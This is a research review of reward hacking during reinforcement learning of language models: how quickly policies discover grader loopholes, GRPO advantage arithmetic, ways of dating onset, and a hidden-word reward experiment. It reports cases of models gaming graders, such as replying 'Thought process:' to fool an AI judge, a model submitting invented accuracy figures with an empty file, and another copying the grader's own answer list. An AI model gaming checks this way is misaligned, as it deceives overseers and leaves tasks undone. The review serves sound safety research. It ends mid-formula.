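# How quickly language models find flaws in their graders during training

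## How a model is trained against a grader, and what "onset" means

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use it after a model has learned from text, mainly for tasks that a machine can score, such as mathematics and programming. The grader may be a short program that compares numbers, a suite of software tests, a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer) or a second language model acting as judge. Any of these graders may have a flaw that lets it reward an output that does not do the task. Researchers call the flaw a loophole and the output an exploit. Reward hacking means raising the score through exploits instead of doing the work. Most experiments that measure when a model discovers a loophole date from 2026 and use small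 open models, with grader flaws that the experimenters planted or already knew about.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across a clear case while training a model on questions with reference answers. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each reply matched the reference. In one run that collapsed, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct. When the group tested the judge separately, it accepted "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer to 67% of the questions in one multi-subject set.

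A developer who knew in advance when such a collapse would come could train against the flawed grader until shortly before then. Knowing when it began also helps afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from a saved copy that predated the behaviour. Choosing that copy required at least a rough idea of when the behaviour began.

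When a developer has a backlog of similarly serious flaws, it also makes sense to repair first the ones the model will find first. Anthropic reports that by the spring of 2026, reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than its staff could filter or fix them, partly because a person had to judge every training environment that the automated checks flagged. During a freeze of roughly a month, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, add that penalising the hacks a monitor detects may teach a model to hide them, which is a reason to look for training set-ups that delay exploitation instead.

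### One training step

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used GRPO to train a small model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. At each training step, they drew 32 problems and sampled 8 complete responses, or rollouts, to each from the model being trained, called the policy. The judge gave each of the 256 rollouts a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO turned these rewards into relative scores, called advantages, and used them to update the policy's weights before the next step. A run lasted 300 steps, for a total of 76,800 rollouts.

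The advantage measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the average of its group. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, gives the standard form:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

On a hard problem, seven rollouts might contain honest but wrong answers and receive 0, while the eighth consists of the single symbol "{" and receives 1. The group mean is 0.125, and the sample standard deviation is √((0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) ÷ 7), or about 0.354. The rewarded rollout has an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.354, or about 2.5, and each of the others has about −0.35. The update makes the tokens of the rewarded rollout more probable and those of the other seven less probable, in proportion to these advantages and to the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of each update. The calculation does not depend on whether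 the rewarded rollout solved the problem.

The same exploit would have a smaller advantage if more of the group were rewarded. If q is the share of the group that the grader rewards, each rewarded rollout in a group of eight has an advantage of √(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q)). The advantage is 1.6 when two of the eight succeed, 0.94 when four do and 0.35 when seven do. A developer can also switch off the division by the standard deviation, an option that Hugging Face offers because the division may bias training according to the difficulty of the question. A rewarded rollout would then have an advantage of 0.875 if it were the only one in its group and 0.5 if half the group were rewarded. The ratio between the two would be 1.75, compared with about 2.6 in the standard form.

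If all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common enough that the training framework Swift logs the share of samples in such groups. In an extreme case, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*) trained a model to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked an action. One of their graders checked only whether the verdict, "allow" or "block", was right. The model already gave the right verdict nearly every time, so rewards rarely differed within a group, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

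Groups with equal rewards matter for loopholes both early and late in a run. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, every sample scores zero until one exploits the grader successfully, and that sample then gets the full advantage of 2.5. Later, when all eight samples in a group are exploits and the grader accepts them all, the advantages are zero again, so the reward no longer pushes the policy in any direction, including away from the exploit.

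### Four dates for one discovery

A model might be said to have "found" a loophole when it first produces the exploit, when the grader first rewards the exploit, when the exploit's share of outputs begins a small but lasting rise, or when exploits become the majority of outputs. These steps can be far apart. In a hypothetical run with 256 rollouts per step, one rollout in a thousand contains the exploit at the start, the grader accepts half of these, and the odds of producing the exploit grow by 5% at every step. Real growth is less even, but the exploit's share follows a familiar curve that stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

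| Event in the invented run | Training step | Share of outputs with the exploit | Rewarded exploits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exploit sampled (expected) | 4 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |
| First exploit rewarded (expected) | 7 | 0.1% | about 1 |
| Share 5 points above its start at two tests in a row, with a test every 10 steps | 90 | 7.5% | about 200 |
| Exploits in at least half of the rollouts | 143 | 50.5% | about 1,900 |

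One researcher could truthfully report step 7 as the onset for this run and another step 143. The two early dates are also largely due to chance. In about 23% of repetitions, the first exploit would appear in the first step, but that would barely help predict what follows, since a single rewarded rollout among 256 changes the policy only slightly. These dates depend on the starting rate (the share of outputs that contain the exploit before training) and the acceptance rate (the share of those that the grader rewards), and hardly at all on whether the policy later learns the exploit.

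For this reason, researchers usually record the onset, the training step at which exploitation first meets a stated threshold. Lyu and colleagues set the threshold at a rise of 5 percentage points that holds for two consecutive evaluations, and Deng and colleagues set it at half of all rollouts. A lower threshold detects exploitation earlier but is more likely to mistake noise for an onset. In the 24 core runs of Lyu and colleagues, the 5-point rule found nine onsets. Halving the threshold and accepting a single evaluation added three more, each based on a handful of the 200 outputs tested. Doubling the threshold to 10 points lost none, so every lasting 5-point rise in those runs grew to at least 10 points, and the exact threshold made little difference to whether a run counted as showing exploitation.

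The choice of definition can still change the onset date considerably. If a developer stopped the invented run at the majority date, the policy would already have received about 1,900 rewards for cheating. A developer who wants a clean model needs to know the date of the small rise, or an even earlier one. A forecast of the majority date instead estimates how long the run will keep producing mostly honest work.

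### Steps, rollouts or rewarded exploits

Most onsets are reported in steps because training programs count steps, but the number of rollouts per step varies between runs. In the runs of Deng and colleagues, it ranges from 128 to 1,024, so a hundred steps can mean 12,800 rollouts or 102,400. An exploit that appears at a constant rate of one in a thousand rollouts would appear about 13 times in the first case and about 102 times in the second. Two policies with the same tendency to cheat and the same grader could therefore differ in onset solely because their runs use different numbers of rollouts per step. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per prompt can bring onset to an earlier step.

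Counting rollouts removes that difference but introduces another. The policy changes only when the algorithm updates it, and 12,800 rollouts amount to a hundred updates at the small batch size but only twelve or thirteen at the large one. An exploit that grows a little with each update therefore has far more chances to grow at the small batch size. Neither way of counting corrects for the learning rate, which also matters and which Deng and colleagues varied sevenfold between runs.

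A third possibility is to count rewarded exploits, since these are the events that teach the behaviour. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, an exploit was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its onset. That range is fairly narrow given how much the judges and starting rates differed, though the highest count is still more than three times the lowest. Some spread is expected, because a reward with an advantage of 2.5 teaches more than one with an advantage of 0.35. Counting also requires a program that recognises the exploit in every rollout, and the count can't be known before the run.

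Hours of computing are the worst measure of onset, because the exploit changes how long training takes. Runs by Lyu and colleagues took 5.5 to 7 hours when the policy kept writing out solutions, but 2.7 hours when an exploit became dominant and shortened the responses. The most useful report of an onset gives the step, the rollouts per step and the learning rate, so that readers can convert the step to other measures.

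### Gold checks and censored runs

Experimenters can't determine any of these dates from the training reward alone, because the reward rises both when a policy learns the task and when it learns to cheat. To tell the two apart, they also record a gold check, a trusted measure of real success that isn't used to reward the policy.

Arunkumar and colleagues built their experiment around an exact score for explanations. Their access rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out which features of a situation determine each decision. One of their graders rewarded an explanation if the features it cited were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize superfluous ones. The policy learned to add superfluous features, and late in training a typical explanation cited eight when three were enough. By the end, the grader's score was 0.940, but the exact score had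 fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871 on average over two runs, so the task was learnable.

Outside such constructed settings, the gold check is often another model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics against a small AI judge. At each checkpoint, they also had GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. The two scores tracked each other for about 450 iterations and then diverged. The policy had begun to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. This comparison dates the exploitation only as reliably as GPT-4o grades, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o itself accepts bare punctuation as a correct answer on up to 35% of problems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies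 likewise earned high marks from the "gold-standard" judge by producing adversarial outputs. A gold check with the same weakness as the grader will miss the onset or date it too late. A fixed rule is safer where the answer is a number. The rule that Lyu and colleagues used agreed with a blind audit by hand on 195 of 200 responses, and the five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format.

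Even a perfect check of the result can overlook an exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested finished models rather than models in training, describes one exploit that such a check caught and one that it could not. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, asked to train and evaluate a small classifier, read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. A hidden recomputation exposed it. OpenAI's o3, asked to extract a list of identifiers from a log, found the grader's own copy of the list and pasted it in. Its answer was correct, so only the record of the files it had opened revealed the shortcut. Timing studies therefore tend to pair the gold check with detectors for particular exploits. They also need a measurement from before training, because any wrong answers the grader accepts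 at step 0 are errors that the policy has not yet learned to seek out.

Many runs end before any onset. These runs are censored, meaning we know only that any onset would come after the last step, and more training might never have produced one. Lyu and colleagues did 21 runs on hard problems with policies that had seen examples of the exploits in earlier fine-tuning, and 9 of those runs reached step 300 without an onset. Deng and colleagues treat the last step as the onset when scoring their forecasts, which makes exploitation look earlier than it was. Leaving censored runs out is usually worse, because the remaining runs are the ones with early onsets.

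A grader can have exploitable flaws even if a run against it is censored. Lyu and colleagues also trained a policy that had not seen the examples, against the same small judge that Huang and colleagues' policy had learned to fool. It produced a known exploit five times in 76,800 rollouts, and the run ended without an onset. Policies that had seen the examples exploited that judge in all three runs on hard problems.

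## Why rarer exploits take longer to find: the arithmetic

Before training can reinforce an exploit, the policy has to produce it and the grader has to accept it. The exploit then has to grow from a rare output into a common one. A low starting rate lengthens both the search and the growth, but the two times scale differently with that rate. Whether a very rare exploit matters in a run of ordinary length depends on which scaling dominates.

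### The search

Suppose the policy produces N rollouts per step, a share p of them contain the exploit, and the grader accepts a share f of those. The expected number of rewarded exploits per step, which Lyu and colleagues call the exposure, is

exposure = N × p × f

With 256 rollouts per step, a starting rate of 1% and an acceptance rate of 0.75, the exposure is 1.92, meaning that a step produces an average of 1.92 rewarded exploits. The actual number varies from step to step, and the chance that a step produces none is (1 − 0.0075)²⁵⁶, or about 15%. The first rewarded exploit takes an average of 1 ÷ (p × f) = 1 ÷ 0.0075 ≈ 133 rollouts, or about half a step.

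While the policy still behaves as it did at the start, the mean wait in steps is 1 ÷ exposure, so halving p, f or N doubles it. Long waits are unpredictable because their standard deviation is about as large as their mean. At a starting rate of 0.01%, with N and f as before, the mean wait is 52 steps, but about one run in ten would hit the exploit within the first 5 or 6 steps, and one in twenty would not have hit it after 156.

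The time needed to find an exploit rarely explains by itself why the exploit doesn't take hold. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of exploit in 174,760 responses from their base policy before any seeding (adding examples of the exploits to the fine-tuning data), and found them in only 19. If a judge accepted every one, the exposure would be about 0.028 rewarded exploits per step, and the mean wait would be 36 steps. A 300-step run would then contain about eight rewarded exploits. The unseeded runs showed no onset, so a handful of rewards was evidently not enough to cause one.

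### The growth

The natural scale for growth is the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero when the exploit makes up half of all outputs and strongly negative when it is rare. If every step adds a constant k to the log-odds, the exploit reaches half of all outputs after

ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ k steps

In the previous section's invented run, the exploit started at 0.1% and its odds grew by 5% per step. That makes k = ln 1.05, or about 0.049, and the formula gives 142 steps. Halving a small starting rate adds ln 2 ÷ k steps, about 14 here, no matter how rare the exploit was.

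Another assumption is that the policy must collect a fixed number of rewards, R, before the exploit takes hold. If rewards keep arriving at about their initial rate, the delay is R ÷ (N × p × f), so halving the starting rate doubles the delay. The table compares the two assumptions for N = 256 and f = 0.75, with R = 400 and k = 0.022 chosen so that the delays agree at a starting rate of 1%.

| Starting rate | Exposure | Mean wait for the first reward (steps) | Delay if 400 rewards are needed (steps) | Delay if growth is steady (steps) |
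|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.92 | 0.5 | 210 | 210 |
| 0.5% | 0.96 | 1 | 420 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 5 | 2,100 | 310 |
| 0.01% | 0.019 | 52 | 21,000 | 420 |

If the exploit in the last row needed a fixed number of rewards to take over, a developer planning a 1,000-step run could ignore it. If it grew steadily, it would take over before step 500. But growth can't literally be steady at such a low rate, because about 98% of the early steps would contain no rewarded exploit to reinforce.

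### Two theories of the update

Both assumptions have support in the theory of policy training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a policy as a mixture of fixed behaviours and let training change only their shares. Each behaviour has a logit, an adjustable score that determines its share. Under plain gradient ascent, the logit grows at a speed equal to

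current share × (the behaviour's average reward − the policy's average reward)

A rare exploit therefore grows slowly even if the grader always accepts it. The policy samples it seldom, so it gets few pushes.

This can be turned into a delay. If each rewarded exploit raises the log-odds by a small amount c, a rare exploit's share rises by about c × N × f × p² per step. Going from a share p₀ to a share p₁ then takes

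(1/p₀ − 1/p₁) ÷ (c × N × f) steps

A rise from 1% to 6% takes 83 units of time on this scale, and a rise from 0.1% to 5.1% takes 980. The number of rewards needed also grows, but only from 1.8 ÷ c to 3.9 ÷ c. An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore needs nearly twelve times as many steps and about twice as many rewards, so the "fixed number of rewards" is an approximation.

Barzdukas and colleagues note that the result changes under natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the output probabilities. The current share then drops out of the formula for the logit, leaving the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing species. Under this equation, a fixed gap in reward makes the log-odds grow at a steady rate, so the delay depends on the logarithm of 1/p.

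GRPO theorists have used both pictures. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with noisy rewards, models the expected GRPO update as a small step along a natural-gradient path. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise derives updates that add to the log-odds of success, though the log-odds grow steadily only if the additions stay the same size. By contrast, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with just two possible responses, in which the expected time for GRPO to learn a rare success grows at least in proportion to 1/p. That time falls to the order of log(1/p) only if the trainer supplies hints strong enough to produce successes at a reliable rate.

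They study correct answers to hard problems, but the algebra also applies to exploits because GRPO uses only the reward. They also prove that when success is rare, the expected GRPO update shrinks in proportion to the success rate. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't prevent this, because most groups contain no successes and contribute nothing to the update. For exploits that occur far less than once per group, this finite-sample argument seems the more realistic one.

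Whether a delay is logarithmic can also depend on whether it is counted in training rounds or in rollouts. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified model, that a rare kind of response with initial probability p can become dominant within on the order of log((1 − p)/p) rounds. The task is to find the parity of a string of bits. Responses that write out the working are reliably right, while short responses are guesses that are right half the time. If each round retrains the model only on its own correct responses, the odds of a worked response roughly double per round. But every round needs enough samples to include some worked responses, and that number still grows as 1/p, so the delay can be much longer when counted in rollouts.

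A third result comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025), which analyses GRPO without clipping (the usual limit on how far one update can go) and with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Mroueh proves that any value the success rate settles at is higher than its starting value. This supports amplification but doesn't give a growth rate per training step, because each iteration in the analysis solves the optimisation problem completely, which would take many ordinary updates. The success rate can also swing widely before it settles. For example, with a starting rate of 0.1% and a penalty weight of 5, the formula gives 35% after one iteration and 0.15% after the next.

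### Telling the predictions apart

The number of rewarded exploits before onset does little to distinguish the two accounts. Under steady growth, most rewards come during the last few doublings, when the exploit is already fairly common. The total up to a share p₁ is about N × f × (p₁ − p₀) ÷ k, which hardly depends on the starting rate p₀ when p₀ is small. With the table's values and a rise of 5 percentage points, the total is roughly 440 rewards, so an experimenter who found about 400 rewards before every onset could not rule out either account.

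Runs that differ only in starting rate are more informative, especially if the rates span a factor of ten or more. On a plot of log onset against log starting rate, the fixed-number assumption gives a line with a slope of −1. Steady growth gives an almost flat curve, with an average slope of about −0.18 between starting rates of 1% and 0.1% in the table. Lyu and colleagues found onsets close to inversely proportional to exposure, but the exposures they compared differed in acceptance rate as well as starting rate.

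The shape of a single run can also help distinguish the two kinds of growth. Under steady growth, the log-odds of the exploit rise in a straight line from the first step, whereas pushes proportional to its current share keep them nearly flat for a long time before they bend upwards. Seeing the early part takes a lot of sampling, because at a share of 0.1%, a step with 256 rollouts contains an exploit only about a quarter of the time. Forty steps pooled would contain about ten exploits.

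### What sets the speed

An accepted exploit does not gain ground automatically, since its advantage depends on the rest of its group. Let q be the share of all responses that the grader accepts. In a large group, an accepted response has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and a rejected one has −√(q/(1 − q)), as Mroueh derives from the mean and variance of a yes-or-no reward. An exploit is accepted with probability f and rejected with probability 1 − f, so its expected advantage is

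f × √((1 − q)/q) − (1 − f) × √(q/(1 − q)) = (f − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

The sign of the expected advantage depends only on f − q. If the grader accepts an exploit 60% of the time, training makes the exploit more common when the average response passes 20% of the time and less common when it passes 65% of the time. The growth rate k rises with the expected advantage and the learning rate. Lyu and colleagues multiply the expected advantage by the starting rate to get a score that, unlike exposure alone, accounts for how often other responses pass.

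Hard prompts speed up exploitation because honest attempts at them usually fail. Early in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. At the midpoints of these ranges, an exploit with f = 0.75 has an expected advantage of 1.33 on hard problems and 0.23 on easy ones. With f = 0.6, the figures are 0.96 and −0.08, so training on the easy problems would slowly remove the exploit.

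The outcomes are consistent with this. None of the runs on easy problems reached an onset, although some exploits in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4. At that rate, 300 steps would give about 2,800 rewards, several times the number that preceded any onset on hard problems. The two sets of problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Switching off the division by the standard deviation would leave most of the gap between the two sets, since at f = 0.75, f − q alone is 0.54 on the hard problems and 0.11 on the easy ones.

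Growth slows as the exploit fills the groups, because q then approaches f. The formula also shows that a model is less likely to exploit a loophole while honest work earns the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two behaviours both earn the maximum reward, plain gradient ascent widens the gap in favour of the one that was more common at the start. A rare exploit therefore becomes even less common relative to a common honest solution that earns at least as much reward.

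More rollouts per step shorten the search proportionally. With 1,024 rollouts instead of 256, the exposure in the first example rises from 1.92 to 7.68, and steps without a rewarded exploit become very rare. Deng and colleagues say this is probably why onset came earlier in their runs with more rollouts per prompt.

Larger groups may also reinforce each discovery more strongly. If only one response out of K earns a reward, its advantage is √(K − 1), which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Each response counts for less in the average over a larger group, but the group is more likely to contain a success. According to the formula from Phan and colleagues, the net push on a very rare success, averaged over the group, grows as √(K − 1), so it roughly doubles when the group grows from 16 to 64. This effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and it fades on prompts where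 honest answers often earn rewards too.

### Where the arithmetic fails

If the starting rate is exactly zero, the model never finds the exploit, whatever the learning rate. In Mroueh's equations, a success rate of zero stays at zero. He also trained a small model on school mathematics and estimated its success rate on each test question from 50 samples. The average rose from 21% to 37.5%, but questions that started at zero barely improved.

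An exploit's probability is rarely exactly zero, since a language model assigns some probability to almost any string, but the sampling settings can make it zero. When sampling rollouts, Deng and colleagues discarded the least likely next tokens, those in roughly the last 5% of probability, while Lyu and colleagues kept every token. An exploit that begins with a very unlikely token could therefore occur in Lyu and colleagues' rollouts but be impossible in Deng and colleagues'. A count of zero among the samples may only mean that the sample was too small. Deng and colleagues replace such zeros with a small positive number in their simulator, because the log-odds of zero are undefined.

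Using one starting rate for the whole run also hides differences between prompts. The policy may cheat often on a few prompts and never on the rest, and learning to cheat on the few can raise the rate elsewhere. The simulator of Deng and colleagues therefore gives each prompt its own rate, and rewards on one prompt shift the rates on all the others. A prompt's rate can then rise from zero, and the exploit can take over sooner than a separate calculation for each prompt would suggest. Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with a higher starting rate can reach onset later than one with a lower rate. This is consistent with the arithmetic because two policies can differ in k as well as in p, so the starting rate alone doesn't determine which reaches onset first.

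A rare exploit may also disappear before the grader ever rewards it, because training makes other rewarded outputs more likely and everything else less likely. Suppose the exploit with a starting rate of 0.01% and an exposure of 0.019 loses 1% of its share per step until its first reward. At that rate of decline, the expected number of rewards over an unlimited run is only 1.92, and in about 15% of runs the exploit would never receive one. In a run by Lyu and colleagues with two seeded exploits, the judge accepted one more often than the other, yet that exploit vanished from the outputs without ever displacing the other.

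### Does training only amplify?

These calculations treat training as a change in how often the policy does things it could already do. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning does more than this. Lyu and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025) for the view that training on automatically checked rewards mostly reweights outputs that the base model already samples. If so, the policy cannot learn an exploit that is too rare to appear in the run's rollouts.

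Barzdukas and colleagues show that reweighting alone can change a model's behaviour a lot. They fine-tuned a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who solves questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B fell to zero, even though the underlying questions were identical. Because the model had been built as a mixture, the experiment shows only that training can work by selecting among existing behaviours.

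Selection can also look like a new ability when it makes responses the model already produces more common. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models in which about a quarter of sampled responses contained the full working for a parity problem. The single most likely response was still a short guess, so accuracy measured on that response alone was no better than chance. After brief reinforcement learning, it was 100%. When they began reinforcement learning too early in the model's training, the responses grew longer but sometimes remained wrong, because the model had not yet learned the full working.

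The claim that training only amplifies behaviour the model already samples is harder to test when the behaviour is very rare, because whether it shows up depends on how many samples one draws. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a million has about a 7% chance of appearing in 76,800 rollouts from the starting policy. Training might still produce it in stages, if rewards for a crude shortcut made a more elaborate one likelier. Each stage would be amplification, but a delay predicted from the elaborate exploit's rate at step 0 would be far too long. Measuring starting rates again at later checkpoints would reveal this. Timing experiments with planted or previously catalogued exploits can't settle whether training only amplifies, since their detectors cover only behaviour that the experimenters already know.

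## A hidden reward for one word: six starting rates compared

An experimenter can tell steady growth apart from slower kinds by training on exploits that differ mainly in starting rate. Jessica Li of Prime Intellect, a company that offers reinforcement learning as a hosted service, published a small comparison of this kind in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026). Li had a language model write short texts and secretly rewarded it for using one chosen word. A program can detect a word without error, so the acceptance rate is 100%, and Li could change the starting rate by choosing a more or less common word.

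### The set-up

Li trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. On this service the batch size counts rollouts, according to Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, so a full run has 12,800 rollouts. Li used a learning rate of 0.0001, the service's default for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed.

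Most of the prompts asked for prose that followed a list of rules. One asked for a short text on the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words each, with no commas, at least two uses of "energy" and five further rules. A program checked every rule, and in the standard version the visible reward was the share of rules that the text passed. The hidden reward was 1 if the text contained the chosen word, usually "silver", and 0 otherwise. Li combined the two with a weight w:

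combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. With nine rules and a hidden reward of weight w, breaking one rule lowers the score by (1 − w) ÷ 9, so breaking a rule to fit in "silver" raises the total whenever w is above 0.1. At a weight of 0.3, a text that follows six rules without the word scores 0.47, while one that follows five and includes it scores 0.69. Li reports neither the weight used in the published runs nor the number of responses per prompt, and both affect how fast a word spreads.

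To compare starting rates, Li dropped the rules and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. When several words earned the hidden reward at once, the ones most closely associated with forests spread fastest. Li then rewarded each word in a separate run. Li chose the six words by trial and error to cover a wide range of closeness to the topic.

### Six words, six delays

The first, second and fourth columns below are from Li. The other two are calculated from Li's figures. One assumes that the log-odds of the word grow by 0.22 at every step. The other assumes that the delay is inversely proportional to the starting rate, with "midnight" as the reference point.

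| Word | Starting rate | Expected stories with the word per step, at the start | Steps until half the stories contain it | Steps if growth is steady | Steps if inversely proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 | 29 | 180 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 26 | 90 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 24 | 60 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
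| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li concludes that above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of that rate saves three to five steps. Only two measured delays support this, because "whisper" was in most stories before training began. Steady growth of 0.22 per step fits both delays.

The three rarest words took much longer than the predicted 24 to 29 steps. The delays in the table grow more steeply below a starting rate of 1%, although Li writes that the relationship flattens there. Each halving of the starting rate adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight" and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean". The single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" adds more than 55. The only flat stretch is between "copper" and "ocean". Li's description would fit the whole range only on a graph with the starting rate on the vertical axis and the delay on the horizontal one.

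Li attributes the long delays to an early "search" phase. If "search" means waiting for the first rewarded story, that phase is too short to explain them. At the reported starting rate, the first "Tuesday" should appear after about 5 steps on average, with only a 2% chance of none in 20 steps. Most of the delay must therefore come after the first reward, while the word is still rare.

Li's description of the "silver" runs fits this. The word stayed near zero for a while, then climbed to about half of all texts in roughly 20 steps. If "near zero" means about 1%, the log-odds grew by about 0.23 per step during the climb, almost exactly as fast as for "midnight" and "forgotten". Words may therefore take about 20 steps to go from 1% to half of all stories, whatever their starting rate. If so, "copper" and "ocean" took about 25 steps to reach 1%, and "Tuesday" took about 80.

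Plain gradient ascent predicts slow growth at low shares, since it pushes a behaviour in proportion to its current share. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result: the expected update for a prompt is close to zero when the rewards of its responses have a small standard deviation. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that earn the reward. The standard deviation starts at 0.04 for "Tuesday" and 0.12 for "midnight", and reaches 0.5 when the word is in half the stories.

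Prime Intellect's software may also boost rare successes less than standard GRPO does. By default, it does not divide by the standard deviation, according to Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*. If only the hidden reward varies, a lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875 × w instead of about 2.5.

Plain gradient ascent doesn't fit the whole table either. It would make the delay for "midnight" nearly six times that for "forgotten", but the reported delay is only 1.6 times as long. Some of the differences may come from the words themselves. When Li rewarded "Tuesday", the model began writing a different type of story. "Iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest tale. A word that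 requires a new kind of story may spread more slowly than one that can be added as a single adjective, even if both start at the same rate.

The delays are also a poor guide to other training set-ups. If use of "midnight" grew steadily, it rose by its first 5 percentage points after about 30 rewarded stories, whereas onset in Lyu and colleagues' experiments came only after hundreds of rewarded exploits. Their stricter rule for onset explains only part of that gap.

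### How firm the figures are

The six starting rates may have been measured on 640 stories. Li doesn't give the sample size, but 640 is plausible because all six rates match whole counts out of 640 (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535) and it is five batches of 128. The three higher rates also match whole counts out of 128 (2, 10 and 107), so they may come from a single batch. A larger sample, such as 1,280, would also fit all six.

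If the sample was 640 stories, the starting rate of "Tuesday" is based on one story. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.004% to 0.87% for "Tuesday", 0.04% to 1.12% for "copper", and 0.10% to 1.36% for "ocean". They overlap so much that the true order of the three words could easily be different. "Ocean" and "copper", which had delays of 44 and 45 steps, may have had the same starting rate, or one rate may have been several times the other.

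Slower growth at low shares is a better explanation for the reported delays than errors of this size, though such errors could also make growth look slower than it was. If each word waited for its first reward and then grew steadily by 0.22 per step, true starting rates of about 0.07% for "copper" and "ocean" and 0.013% for "Tuesday" would reproduce the delays. But at those rates, samples of 640 stories would contain only about one occurrence of the three words in total, whereas the reported rates correspond to six. The chance of six or more is about one in 2,000. Li's trial-and-error choice of words makes that figure less reliable but doesn't change which explanation is better.

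Each word's delay appears to come from a single run, since Li gives one figure per condition and no repeats, random seeds or error bars. Two of the "silver" runs suggest how much the timing may vary by chance. The word appeared in half of all texts at step 58 in the standard version with all the rules, and at step 64 in the version with no system message, which seems to have been the same set-up. The gap may partly reflect the definition, since Li required the word to stay above half in the second run. Even so, a difference of six steps between single runs is weak evidence that two conditions differ.

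According to Li, a run costs $0.64 and takes 30 minutes, so the experiment is easy to repeat. Ten runs for each of the six words would cost about $40.

### When the visible task is too hard or too easy

In another set of runs, Li kept the prompts and the hidden reward for "silver" the same and changed only how the program computed the visible reward.

| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half the texts contain "silver" |
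|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text passes every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text passes any rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Li's explanation is that the two rewards compete for a limited amount of learning per step. The hidden word gets all of that learning when the visible task is impossible or already solved, and less when the model can still improve at the visible task. The order of the five runs agrees with this, and in the slowest run the word never took over completely.

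The sizes of the gaps are less convincing. The visible reward hardly varied in the first three runs, so this explanation predicts that they should have taken about equally long. They reached half at steps 38, 47 and 51. That 13-step spread is wider than the 7-step gap between the slowest of them and the standard version. The two runs with a gradually improving task differ by 19 steps, almost as much as the standard and impossible versions do. Only the 77-step result is clearly different from the rest, and it comes from a single run.

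How the competition works is also unclear. With Prime Intellect's default advantage, the two rewards simply add up:

advantage = (1 − w) × (visible reward − its group mean) + w × (hidden reward − its group mean)

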